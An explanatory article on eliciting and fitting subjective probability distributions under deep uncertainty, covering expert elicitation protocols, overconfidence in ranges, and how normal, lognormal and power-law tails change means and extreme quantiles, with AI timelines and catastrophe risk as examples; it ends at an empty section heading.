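# Choosing and combining subjective probability distributions under deep uncertainty: normal, beta, heavy-tailed and mixture

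## What a subjective distribution is and where deep uncertainty begins

A subjective probability distribution describes how likely one person thinks each possible value of an uncertain quantity is. Statisticians use such distributions as starting points for analysing data, and risk analysts use them in models when data are scarce. People who forecast the long-run effects of artificial intelligence rely on them heavily because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to draw on. A forecaster usually states two or three numbers, such as a range and a best guess, and someone then has to fit a full distribution to them. Many distributions fit the same few numbers, and they can lead to very different conclusions.

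Suppose two analysts estimate the damage from the worst cyberattack of the coming decade. Both give a 90% range of $1 billion to $100 billion, with a 5% chance of less damage and a 5% chance of more. For both, outcomes up to $100 billion contribute about $20 billion to the average. They differ only about attacks costing more than $100 billion. The first analyst expects such an attack to cost around $150 billion, which adds 0.05 × 150 = $7.5 billion to the average. The second thinks it could shut down banks and power grids for months and cost around $10 trillion, which adds $500 billion. Their averages are about $27.5 billion and $520 billion, a factor of 19 apart, even though their 90% ranges are identical.

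The average also depends on how the probability is distributed within the range. The middle 90% of the probability could sit close to $1 billion or close to $100 billion, so that part alone could contribute anything from $0.9 billion to $90 billion to the average.

### Reading a distribution

A probability distribution is like a kilogram of sand poured along a ruler whose marks are the possible values. The *density* is the height of the sand at each mark. The probability that the quantity lies between two marks is the share of the sand between them; the height itself is not a probability. For a density $f$, the probability of a value between $a$ and $b$ is $\int_a^b f(x)\,dx$, and the total over all values is 1.

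If we push a brush along the ruler from left to right, the *cumulative distribution* $F(x)$ is the share of the sand it has collected by the time it reaches $x$. This share rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. A *quantile* is the mark at which the brush has collected a given share, so we find it by reading the same curve in reverse. The 95% quantile has 95% of the sand to its left, and the analysts' 90% range ran from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

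People use three numbers as the "middle" of a distribution. The *mode* is the mark under the highest point of the sand. The *median* is the 50% quantile, the mark with half the sand on each side. The *mean*, $\int x f(x)\,dx$, is the point where the ruler would balance on a finger if the ruler itself weighed nothing, so a grain affects it more the further out it lies. For five equally likely values of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 40, the mode is 1, the median is 3 and the mean is 10. If the 40 becomes 400, the mode and median stay the same, but the mean rises to 82.

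That example has *skew*, meaning that one side stretches out further than the other. The *tail* is the thin part of the distribution far from the peak, and its important property is how fast it thins. In an exponential tail, each further step of the same length removes the same proportion of the remaining probability, so if half the probability lies beyond 10, a quarter lies beyond 20 and an eighth beyond 30. A *heavy* tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Stating a 95% quantile puts 5% of the probability above that value but doesn't specify how far that 5% extends.

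### Whose probabilities these are

The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), describes a simple demonstration. He asks somebody for the probability that a coin will land heads, and they happily say 50–50. He flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks for their probability now. Most people hesitate and then repeat 50–50, although no randomness remains: the coin has landed and he knows how. The first answer was about chance and the second is about ignorance, and the same number serves for both. (Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin, to show the audience that even their first answer rested on trust in him.)

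This does not make the numbers arbitrary. In 1926, the mathematician Frank Ramsey showed that if a person's preferences among gambles are coherent, their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Outcomes also provide a check. On Spiegelhalter's preferred interpretation, a forecaster who says 70% expects 70% of the events they give that probability to happen. That check is weak for an AI catastrophe, because forecasters can only build a record on other questions, since human extinction can't be observed repeatedly.

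The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti went further and wrote that probability does not exist. He also proved, in 1931, a theorem that explains what a distribution over an unknown probability could mean. Suppose someone faces a long series of yes-or-no events and regards the order of the results as irrelevant. De Finetti showed that this person must assign probabilities exactly as if each event had the same unknown chance $\theta$ of happening, independently of the others, with the person's own uncertainty spread over $\theta$. If that uncertainty has density $g$, the probability of any particular sequence with $k$ successes in $n$ trials is

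$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, g(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Spiegelhalter concludes that probability probably does not exist in the everyday world, but that acting as if it did is often useful. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, objects that this "as if" reading blurs de Finetti's point, which was only that probability is not an objective property of the world. The dispute makes little difference to someone choosing a distribution, because on either view the distribution is one person's judgment, and another person with different information may reasonably hold a different one.

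The curve should also change when the person learns something. A *prior* is the distribution they hold before considering a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the distribution they hold afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior at each value by the probability of seeing that evidence if the value were correct, then rescaling the result so that it totals 1. This approach is also standard in philosophy, where theorists represent opinion by subjective probability functions and learning by updating them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*). *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes two uses for an expert's distribution: as the prior in a statistical analysis, or as a direct input to a decision. Data may eventually outweigh a poorly chosen prior, but a poor curve that goes straight into a decision is not corrected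 in this way.

### A probability, a date and a magnitude

Three quantities from debates about AI and the long-run future show how much the choice of curve depends on what the quantity is.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Definitions and time limits vary. Because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, any distribution over it must stay within those bounds. Such a distribution can describe uncertainty about which argument is right. For example, someone might think the risk is 1% if one argument is right and 50% if a rival argument is right, and find the two equally convincing. Their probability of catastrophe is then the mean, 25.5%, which is all they need for a single bet. The spread still matters because it determines how much they should change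 their estimate once they learn which argument is right.

The second quantity is the date when transformative AI arrives, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters call a distribution over such a date a *timeline*. If the event has not happened yet, the distribution starts at the present and has no latest date. Some of the probability may belong to no date at all, because the event may never happen. If someone gives "never" a 20% chance, their cumulative curve levels off at 80%, so they have a median date but no 90% quantile, and their mean date is infinite.

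The value of the long-run future is even harder to put a distribution on. It depends on how many beings will live, for how long and how well, and nobody has established an upper limit for it. It could also be negative, if suffering outweighs everything good. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) allows only positive values, so anyone who picks it has ruled out a future with negative value before looking at any evidence. People also don't agree on a unit of value, and two people who expect the same events can still disagree about what those events are worth.

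### From Knight to deep uncertainty

The idea that ordinary probability can't describe some kinds of uncertainty goes back at least to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. We can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die. We can work out the chance that a building will burn down from records of many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because his situation is too unlike any other to tabulate, so he has to rely on an estimate. Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot.

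Knight insisted that the manufacturer does judge a probability, and probably also how likely his own estimate is to be right, though later writers often read Knight as saying that probabilities do not apply to unique events. He even offered "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty. Unlike an insurer, the manufacturer cannot pool many similar cases to make losses a predictable cost. Knight wrote that when only one case is at issue, the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. He added that a sensible person seldom treats a decision as completely isolated, except when a whole fortune or a life is at stake. An extinction risk looks like the extreme case of that exception. If it is, Knight's reasoning implies that people should act on their estimate of it much as they would on a known chance.

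The phrase "deep uncertainty" got its usual definition from three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who wanted a way to plan decades or even a century ahead. According to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

1. the models that describe how the main forces at work relate to each other;
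2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Lempert and colleagues accept that weighting outcomes by their probabilities is the only logically consistent way to make decisions if the method's assumptions hold, but they doubt that those assumptions hold for the far future. A new technology or a political upheaval could dominate everything else, and nobody knows how likely such events are. They think asking experts does not solve this, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. They also expect people with a stake in the outcome to choose probabilities that favour the policy they already want. So they recommend looking for strategies that do reasonably well across a very wide range of futures.

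The point about motives is a strong objection to using one official distribution to settle a public dispute. It is a weaker objection to one person using a distribution to work out their own view, and Lempert and colleagues accept that a single decision-maker might become confident in a particular set of probabilities. Their point about surprise applies to everyone, and is a reason to widen the tails and distrust precise figures. Whether it is also a reason to give no figures is a separate question.

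Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013), in *Deep uncertainty*, turned the definition into a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance. They count Levels 4 and 5 as deep uncertainty.

| Level | What people can say about the future |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | It is clear enough, though not certain; small changes to the inputs are a sufficient test |
| 2 | There are several possible futures, and each has a probability |
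| 3 | There are several possible futures, in a rough order of likelihood but without probabilities |
| 4 | There are several plausible futures, and people lack the knowledge or the agreement to rank them |
| 5 | They know only that they do not know |

The level of uncertainty depends on the people as well as the question. A forecaster with a settled distribution for the arrival date of transformative AI would place herself at Level 2. If she joins a panel whose other members reject her model and each other's, the panel is at Level 4 on the same question.

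### Wrong numbers and wrong models

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, while structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's form, meaning which causes it includes, how they interact and where the system ends. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (2016) distinguishes the two in its account of deep uncertainty, which involves many plausible models and many plausible parameter values for each.

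A toy timeline shows why the difference matters. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles at a steady pace, and transformative AI needs ten more doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase. A forecaster is confident only that the doubling time lies between four and eight months. The model then puts arrival 40 to 80 months away. All of that spread is parameter uncertainty, and a few more years of measurements would shrink it.

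But growth might level off before the tenth doubling. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like steady doubling, so measurements that give a precise doubling time may provide very little evidence about whether the doubling will continue. If the forecaster gives a 25% chance to growth stopping permanently before the tenth doubling, the latest date in the original range, 80 months, becomes the 75% quantile. There is no longer a finite 90% quantile, because a quarter of the probability is now assigned to "never". No adjustment to the doubling time within the original model could produce this result.

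The same division appears in de Finetti's theorem, where the spread over $\theta$ is parameter uncertainty and the judgment that the order of results does not matter is structural. That judgment fails if, say, each near-miss makes the next accident less likely because people learn from it.

But uncertainty can be deep without being structural, because people can agree on a model and still find no common distribution for one of its inputs. Lempert and colleagues give an example from climate policy. They think scientists might agree on a distribution for climate sensitivity, which measures how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but they see no prospect of agreement on how likely new technology is to make cutting emissions much cheaper.

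A forecaster can include structural doubt in a subjective distribution by giving each candidate model a weight and taking the weighted average of their distributions, which produces a *mixture*. The forecaster in the toy example did this with weights of 75% and 25%. Those weights are also subjective, and usually rest on less evidence than anything inside the models. A model that nobody has thought of gets a weight of zero unless the forecaster sets some probability aside for it.

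## Stating the quantity and asking for judgments

A forecaster can't choose a distribution until the quantity it describes is clearly defined. One test is whether someone who could look up any fact about the future could settle the question without asking what the forecaster meant. "Transformative AI arrives" fails this test, while "World economic output grows by more than 30% in one calendar year, according to the World Bank" passes. The question also needs a deadline, because a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2040 and a 10% risk over all time are very different claims.

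The forecaster next chooses a scale, either years or log years. Suppose her 90% range for the arrival of transformative AI is 2 to 50 years from now. The midpoint is 26 years if she works in years, but 10 years if she works in log years, where equal distances are equal ratios (10 is five times 2, and 50 is five times 10). Log years suit someone who thinks "it could take five times longer than I expect", and plain years suit someone who worries about delays of a fixed length.

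The same issue arises with probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 1% to 0.1% is a drop of 0.9 percentage points, the same as going from 50.9% to 50%, but it divides the risk by ten. On the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the first drop is 2.3 and the second is only 0.04, so log odds work better for comparing small risks.

The next step is to set limits on the quantity. Some limits are logical, such as 0 and 1 for a probability, but others are only opinions about what is plausible. Treating those opinions as hard limits is risky because, under Bayes' rule, a value with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives later. If the event may never happen, the forecaster should first state the probability of "never" and then give quantiles for the case where it does happen.

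### Turning a few quantiles into a curve

Quartiles are the easiest quantiles to check, because a person can compare them with even bets. If her lower quartile is 6 years and her median is 12, she should think the event equally likely to come before year 6 or between years 6 and 12. The 5% and 95% quantiles give more information about the tails, but they are harder to judge. An interviewer can also fix the values and ask for probabilities, such as the chance of arrival within 10 years. Both methods should produce the same curve, but AI researchers have given noticeably different timelines depending on which one a survey used.

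Most common families have two parameters, so two quantiles determine the whole curve. *How to determine distribution parameters from quantiles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as two equations with two unknowns. Its example is the cost-effectiveness of some programme, with a 10% quantile of 5 and a 90% quantile of 15. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the equations are

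$$\mu - 1.28\,\sigma = 5, \qquad \mu + 1.28\,\sigma = 15,$$

so $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 3.9$. A lognormal uses the same equations with $\ln 5$ and $\ln 15$ on the right. The Pareto distribution, the standard power law, has a minimum $m$ and a tail index $\alpha$, and the probability of exceeding $x$ is $(m/x)^\alpha$. Setting this to 0.9 at 5 and 0.1 at 15, then dividing, gives $3^\alpha = 9$. So $\alpha = 2$ and $m = 4.74$.

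| Family | Median | Mean | Value with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22 |
| Lognormal | 8.7 | 9.5 | 33 |
| Pareto | 6.7 | 9.5 | 150 |

All three curves match the two stated quantiles exactly. Their means are close because the range is narrow, but their medians differ, so a third question, asking for the person's median, can test the choice of family. If her median is about 7, the normal describes her view poorly. The question only tests the middle of the curve, so a median of 8.7 is no evidence that her upper tail thins out like a lognormal's.

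A lognormal can fit three symmetric quantiles only if the square of the median equals the lower value times the upper one. For the forecaster with a range of 2 to 50 years, the median would have to be 10. If she says 20, she can reconsider her numbers or use a more flexible family. The modelling program Analytica has a function that takes the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, with optional hard limits. Its *Parametric continuous distributions* recommends this function when nothing else favours a particular shape. She can also use least squares, which picks the parameters that minimise $\sum_i (F(x_i) - p_i)^2$, where $x_i$ is the value she gave for cumulative probability $p_i$. The fitted curve may then miss all of her numbers slightly, so she should see it before anyone uses it.

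### Ranges are usually too narrow

People tend to give quantiles that are too close together. Moore and Healy call this kind of overconfidence "overprecision" and report that people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Experts' ranges are not much better calibrated than novices'. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information-technology professionals about both the university and the IT industry, so each group was expert on half the questions. Overall, their 90% ranges contained the truth 41% of the time when the answer was a percentage and 39% of the time when it was another quantity. On the percentage questions, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were narrower,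 which cancelled most of the benefit. On the other questions the gap was somewhat larger, at 43% for experts and 36% for novices. A second group of students, asked to predict the results for the percentage questions, expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Multiplying the width can correct for this, but the result depends heavily on the scale. If errors follow a normal curve and a "90%" range catches the truth half the time, it needs to be about 2.4 times wider. Widening the range of 2 to 50 years by that factor gives roughly −33 to 85 years on a linear scale and 0.2 to 507 years on a log scale. The correction may also change the average more than the original uncertainty did. Here, the mean of the fitted lognormal rises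 from 16 years to about 172. The psychologist Jon Baron, replying to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubted that any mathematical fix would work consistently, but thought that psychological methods might help a lot.

Changing the question seems to work better. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which the bias almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given range was to contain the answer, instead of producing a range themselves. Haran reduced overprecision, and sometimes eliminated it, by dividing all the possible values into bins and asking for the probability of each. For a quantity with no upper limit, someone still has to decide where the last bin starts.

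*Wide of the Mark*, however, tested people's beliefs about chance events with known distributions and found that their subjective distributions were too wide, so it is hard to justify one widening factor for every forecaster and every way of asking. Someone who has already assigned probabilities to bins may not need any widening.

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes research in which experts were well calibrated only if they received consistent, detailed feedback about their errors. Expert bridge players, for example, get such feedback after every hand. McKenzie and colleagues mention auditors whose 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, but those auditors had received detailed training in subjective probability, so their expertise may not explain their good calibration. It is uncertain how well calibration learned on other questions would carry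 over to judgments about an AI catastrophe.

### Asking a group of experts

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) produces a distribution that a group of experts has agreed on. A facilitator first trains the experts in probability and asks them about their evidence and any personal stake in the answer. Each expert then privately gives a minimum and maximum, a median and two quartiles. Starting with the extremes helps keep them from anchoring on a best guess. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows the curves to the group, who discuss why they differ. Finally, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and check what the resulting curve implies.

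Over half of the publications in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, used some version of SHELF. The drug company GSK typically has one facilitator lead the session while another keeps records and runs the software, according to *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017). In the group stage, GSK asks for the probability that the quantity lies below each of three values, because this makes discussion easier.

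Roger Cooke's classical method weights experts by their performance instead of asking them to agree. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and for some *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The three quantiles create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If $s_k$ is the share that actually falls in bin $k$, $p_k$ is the share that should, and $N$ is the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

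$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, an expert with 1, 4, 5 and 0 answers in the four bins scores 0.68, while an overconfident expert with 2, 3, 2 and 3 scores 0.014. To get each expert's weight, the analyst multiplies the score by a measure of how concentrated the expert's distributions are, and gives zero weight to anyone below a calibration cut-off. If both experts pass the cut-off and their distributions are equally concentrated, the first gets about 49 times the weight of the second.

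Such large differences in weight need good evidence. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate, which is a reason to test experts. The evidence that the weights help is more contested. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 older cases, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the test used the method's own scoring formula on the same questions that had set the weights.

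Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, dealt with the second problem by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, though still on the method's own score. The advantage came from narrower distributions, as average statistical accuracy was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

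The scoring formula also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If they all depend on the same trend, one surprise can make a good expert look bad on most of them. Calleo (2026) simulated this in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* and found that a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts could reject up to 68%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Seed questions about next year's AI benchmark scores would probably have this problem, since most of them depend on the general pace of progress.

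The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines discussion with a mathematical average. Experts make private estimates, see the group's anonymous answers, discuss them and then estimate again. In its four-step question format, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how likely the range is to contain the truth. In the last step, they evaluate a range, the task that nearly removed the bias in the experiments by Winman and colleagues. Participants try to agree on what the terms mean, but they don't seek consensus on the answer. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol, explains that this is meant to keep peer pressure from distorting individual judgments. An analyst can also add seed questions. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of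 an oyster parasite, used 15 of them and split its 18 experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable.

### SHELF against the classical method

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tested both methods on the same three experts, who were helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The experts answered ten seed questions alone, then discussed them and answered again as a group using SHELF. For the classical method, the researchers predicted each answer with weights based on the other nine questions.

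| Source of the distribution | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
| Classical method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 1 | 2939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |

SHELF did best on the two scores that assess the whole distribution, and the classical method had the most accurate medians. But three experts and ten questions are far too few for a general ranking. SHELF also had an advantage, because the experts were seeing the questions for a second time and had facilitators to explain them. On two questions, they moved closer to the truth after thinking more carefully about the time period, which is a benefit of a clear question as much as of SHELF.

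The classical weights were also sensitive to the choice of questions. Expert 1 received no weight, largely because of four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. Without them, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 0.45. The SHELF distributions were also narrower than the others, and Williams and colleagues note that this could reflect either better knowledge or shared overconfidence.

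### Choices hidden in software

Even after a careful elicitation, a program may choose the distribution family without the user noticing. In Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates, typing "2 to 50" creates a lognormal with a 5% quantile of 2 and a 95% quantile of 50. The shorthand accepts only positive values, according to *Dist*, Squiggle's reference page for these functions, which also gave this definition as of January 2026. If the quantity is years until an event, the lognormal has a median of 10 years and a mean of 16. A normal distribution with the same quantiles, which the user has to request by name, has a mean of 26 years and puts a nearly 4% chance on the event having happened in the past.

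The lognormal is a reasonable default here. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for people building simulations, suggests it may suit any positive quantity with no upper limit. Programs differ in how much probability they put inside a range. In Meridian, Google's tool for estimating the effects of advertising, the function *meridian.model.prior_distribution.lognormal_dist_from_range* also turns a range into a lognormal, but by default it puts 95% of the probability inside the range. With the same two numbers, this lowers the mean from 16 to 14.

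Sliders on a forecasting platform can hide similar choices. If a user can adjust only the centre and width of a curve, the designers have already chosen its shape. They have also decided whether the axis shows years on a linear or log scale, and whether any probability can lie beyond its ends.

Checking quantiles that the user never entered is a simple precaution. Squiggle's curve for "2 to 50" has a 99% quantile of about 97 years and assigns no probability to transformative AI never arriving. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never arrives would have to change the curve, even though it matches both numbers she entered.

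## Quantities without an upper limit: normal, lognormal or power law

Suppose a forecaster estimates the damage from an industrial accident, in millions of dollars, and gives 1 and 100 as her 5% and 95% quantiles. Damage can't be negative, and she knows of no upper limit. In the earlier cost-effectiveness example, the range was narrow, so the normal, lognormal and Pareto had similar means. Her range is much wider, so the three distributions match at her two quantiles but differ in nearly every other respect.

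The same equations apply, with 1.645 in place of 1.28 because she gave 5% and 95% quantiles. The normal has a mean of 50.5 and a standard deviation of 49.5/1.645 = 30.1. The lognormal has a median of 10 and a log-scale standard deviation of $\sigma = \ln 10/1.645 = 1.40$, so its mean is $10\,e^{\sigma^2/2} = 26.6$. For the Pareto, $100^\alpha = 0.95/0.05 = 19$, so the tail index $\alpha$ is 0.64 and the minimum $m$ is 0.92.

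| Family | Median | Mean | Chance of exceeding 50 | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 50.5 | 50.5 | 51% | 121 | 143 |
| Lognormal | 10 | 26.6 | 13% | 260 | 756 |
| Pareto | 2.7 | infinite | 8% | 1,240 | 45,000 |

The normal puts 4.7% of its probability below zero, which is reason enough to reject it here. Her 90% range doesn't help her choose between the lognormal and the power law, although their 99.9% quantiles differ by a factor of 60.

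Moving from the lognormal to the Pareto makes the tail heavier and raises the mean from 26.6 to infinity, but it also lowers the median from 10 to 2.7 and makes damage above 50 less likely. So someone who believes in a very heavy tail should usually expect the typical accident to be smaller. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, describes the same effect in bell-shaped curves. A normal has 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean. Fattening the tails to resemble financial markets raises that share to between 75% and 95%, which makes moderately large events rarer even as extreme events become more consequential.

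### Which averages are finite

The *moment* of order $p$ is the mean of $X^p$. The first moment is the mean itself, and the variance is finite only if the second moment is. For a Pareto,

$$E[X^p] = \int_m^\infty x^p\,\frac{\alpha m^\alpha}{x^{\alpha+1}}\,dx = \frac{\alpha\, m^p}{\alpha - p} \quad \text{if } \alpha > p,$$

and otherwise the integral is infinite. The mean is $1.5m$ when $\alpha = 3$ and $11m$ when $\alpha = 1.1$, and there is no finite mean at all once $\alpha$ reaches 1.

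| Tail | Example | Finite mean | Finite variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thin | Normal | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy, but not fat | Lognormal | Yes | Yes |
| Fat, $\alpha > 2$ | Pareto | Yes | Yes |
| Fat, $1 < \alpha \le 2$ | Pareto | Yes | No |
| Fat, $\alpha \le 1$ | Pareto | No | No |

The value of 0.64 in the example is not unusual. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of $\alpha$ for real losses. They report 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber risks, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Any actual set of losses has a finite average, but if $\alpha$ is 1 or less, that average never settles on a fixed value as more losses come in, because sooner or later a single new loss outweighs most of what came before.

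When a quantity has a heavy tail, an extreme total usually comes from one extreme part. Taleb illustrates this by comparing height, which has a thin tail, with wealth, which has a heavy one. Two people with a combined height of 4.1 metres are most likely both about 2.05 metres tall, but if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, it is far more likely that one of them has nearly all of it than that each has half.

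The lognormal is hard to classify because its behaviour depends so much on $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, the top 5% of the probability supplies about 6% of the mean, much as it would for a normal. When $\sigma$ is 1.4, as in the example, it supplies 40%, and when $\sigma$ is 2.5 it supplies 80%. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) proposes a scale for comparing such cases, based on how much data a person needs before an average becomes informative. The scale runs from 0 for a normal to 1 for the fattest tails. All moments of a lognormal are finite, but this has little practical value when the distribution is wide.

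### Processes that produce each curve

When there is little evidence about the tail itself, the best reason for choosing a family is usually the process that produces the quantity.

A normal is the right choice for a sum of many independent parts, none of which makes up much of the total. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a normal as the number of parts grows, provided their variances are finite. The total time for 200 unrelated small tasks and a measurement error with many minor causes are both reasonable candidates. If one late supplier can delay all 200 tasks, the theorem no longer applies. Taleb adds that the approximation becomes accurate in the middle of the curve first, so the sum may look normal there while its far tails are still much heavier than a normal's.

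A normal is also harmless when the range is narrow and far from any limit. With 5% and 95% quantiles of 95 and 105, the 99.9% quantile is 109.4 for a normal and 109.7 for a lognormal, so the choice between them hardly matters. Someone who suspects a fat tail still has to consider it separately.

Multiplying many independent positive factors gives a lognormal, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, traces this explanation to Kapteyn in 1903 and Gibrat around 1930. In their models, something grows or shrinks at each step by a random percentage that doesn't depend on its current size. Even a few modest factors can produce a wide range. Sixteen factors, each equally likely to multiply or divide the result by 1.41, give $\sigma = \sqrt{16}\,\ln 1.41 \approx 1.4$, about the same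 spread as the forecaster's range of 1 to 100.

If a quantity is normally distributed but its variance is uncertain, its overall distribution has heavier tails than a normal. Suppose the variance is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.75, for an average of 1. The quantity then has a 75% chance of falling within one unit of the mean, compared with 68% for a normal with variance 1, and is about twenty times as likely to fall more than four units above the mean. If the variance can take any positive value and follows an inverse-gamma distribution (a standard model for an unknown variance), the result is exactly a *Student-t*, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. The exponent of those tails is the number of "degrees of freedom". A Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the forecaster's two quantiles has a 99.9% quantile of 265, compared with 143 for the normal.

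That curve still allows negative damage, so she might apply the Student-t to the logarithm of the damage instead. But the tail then falls more slowly than any power law, and the mean is infinite however many degrees of freedom she picks.

A power law has no typical scale. In the Pareto example, an accident that has passed $1 million has a 64% chance of passing $2 million, and one that has passed $1 billion has the same chance of passing $2 billion. Several quite different processes produce this pattern.

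One way to get a power law is exponential growth that stops at a random time. Suppose a quantity grows as $e^{bT}$ and the probability that it is still growing after time $t$ is $e^{-at}$. The probability that it ends up larger than $x$ is then $x^{-a/b}$, a power law with exponent $a/b$. If damage doubles every day until somebody contains it, with a 50% chance of containment each day, the exponent is 1 and the mean is infinite. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that this kind of argument is attractive because exponential growth and exponential waiting times are both common.

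Another is cumulative advantage, where things that are already large attract more. In the web model that Mitzenmacher describes, each new page links to one existing page. With probability $q$ the link goes to a page chosen uniformly at random, and otherwise each page's chance of receiving it is proportional to the links it already has. The number of links to a page then has a power-law tail with exponent $1/(1-q)$, which is 2 when $q = 1/2$ and falls towards 1 as $q$ approaches 0.

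Small changes to a process can also turn a lognormal into a power law. The economist Champernowne modelled incomes that double with probability 1/3 and halve with probability 2/3 at each step, but can't fall below a minimum $m$. In the long run, the probability of an income of at least $x$ is $m/x$ at each of the model's income levels, a power law with exponent 1. Without the minimum, the same multiplications would produce a lognormal. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* makes the same point about random multiplication in general. Mitzenmacher suggests that power laws may be the more robust model because a lower limit or a random stopping time is enough to produce one.

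It is hard to infer a mechanism from the shape of a distribution. The psychologist George Miller showed that a monkey hitting keys at random would produce "words" whose frequencies follow a power law, without any growth or competition. So a power law in the data is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, and a forecaster needs an independent reason to think her mechanism is operating.

### Maximum entropy and the choice of scale

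Someone who doesn't know the process can use the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy that agrees with what she does know, so that she adds no further assumptions. Entropy, $-\int f(x)\ln f(x)\,dx$, measures how spread out a distribution is.

If she knows only the average value of some function $T(x)$, the answer has the form

$$f(x) \propto e^{-\lambda T(x)},$$

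where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes that average come out right. Taking $T(x) = (x-\mu)^2$, which fixes the variance around a known mean, gives a normal. Taking $T(x) = \ln x$ above a known minimum gives $e^{-\lambda \ln x} = x^{-\lambda}$, a power law. If she works in logarithms throughout and fixes their mean and variance, she gets a lognormal.

Maximum entropy therefore supports all three families, and the choice between them depends on the scale on which the forecaster thinks an average is meaningful. *The invariances of power law size distributions* argues that a power law and a normal may be the same pattern on different measurement scales. *Invariance in ecological pattern* applies this to the abundance of species, where knowledge of the growth process suggests the logarithm as the natural scale. Without such knowledge, maximum entropy only replaces the problem of choosing a family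 with that of choosing a scale.

### Why data rarely separate a lognormal from a power law

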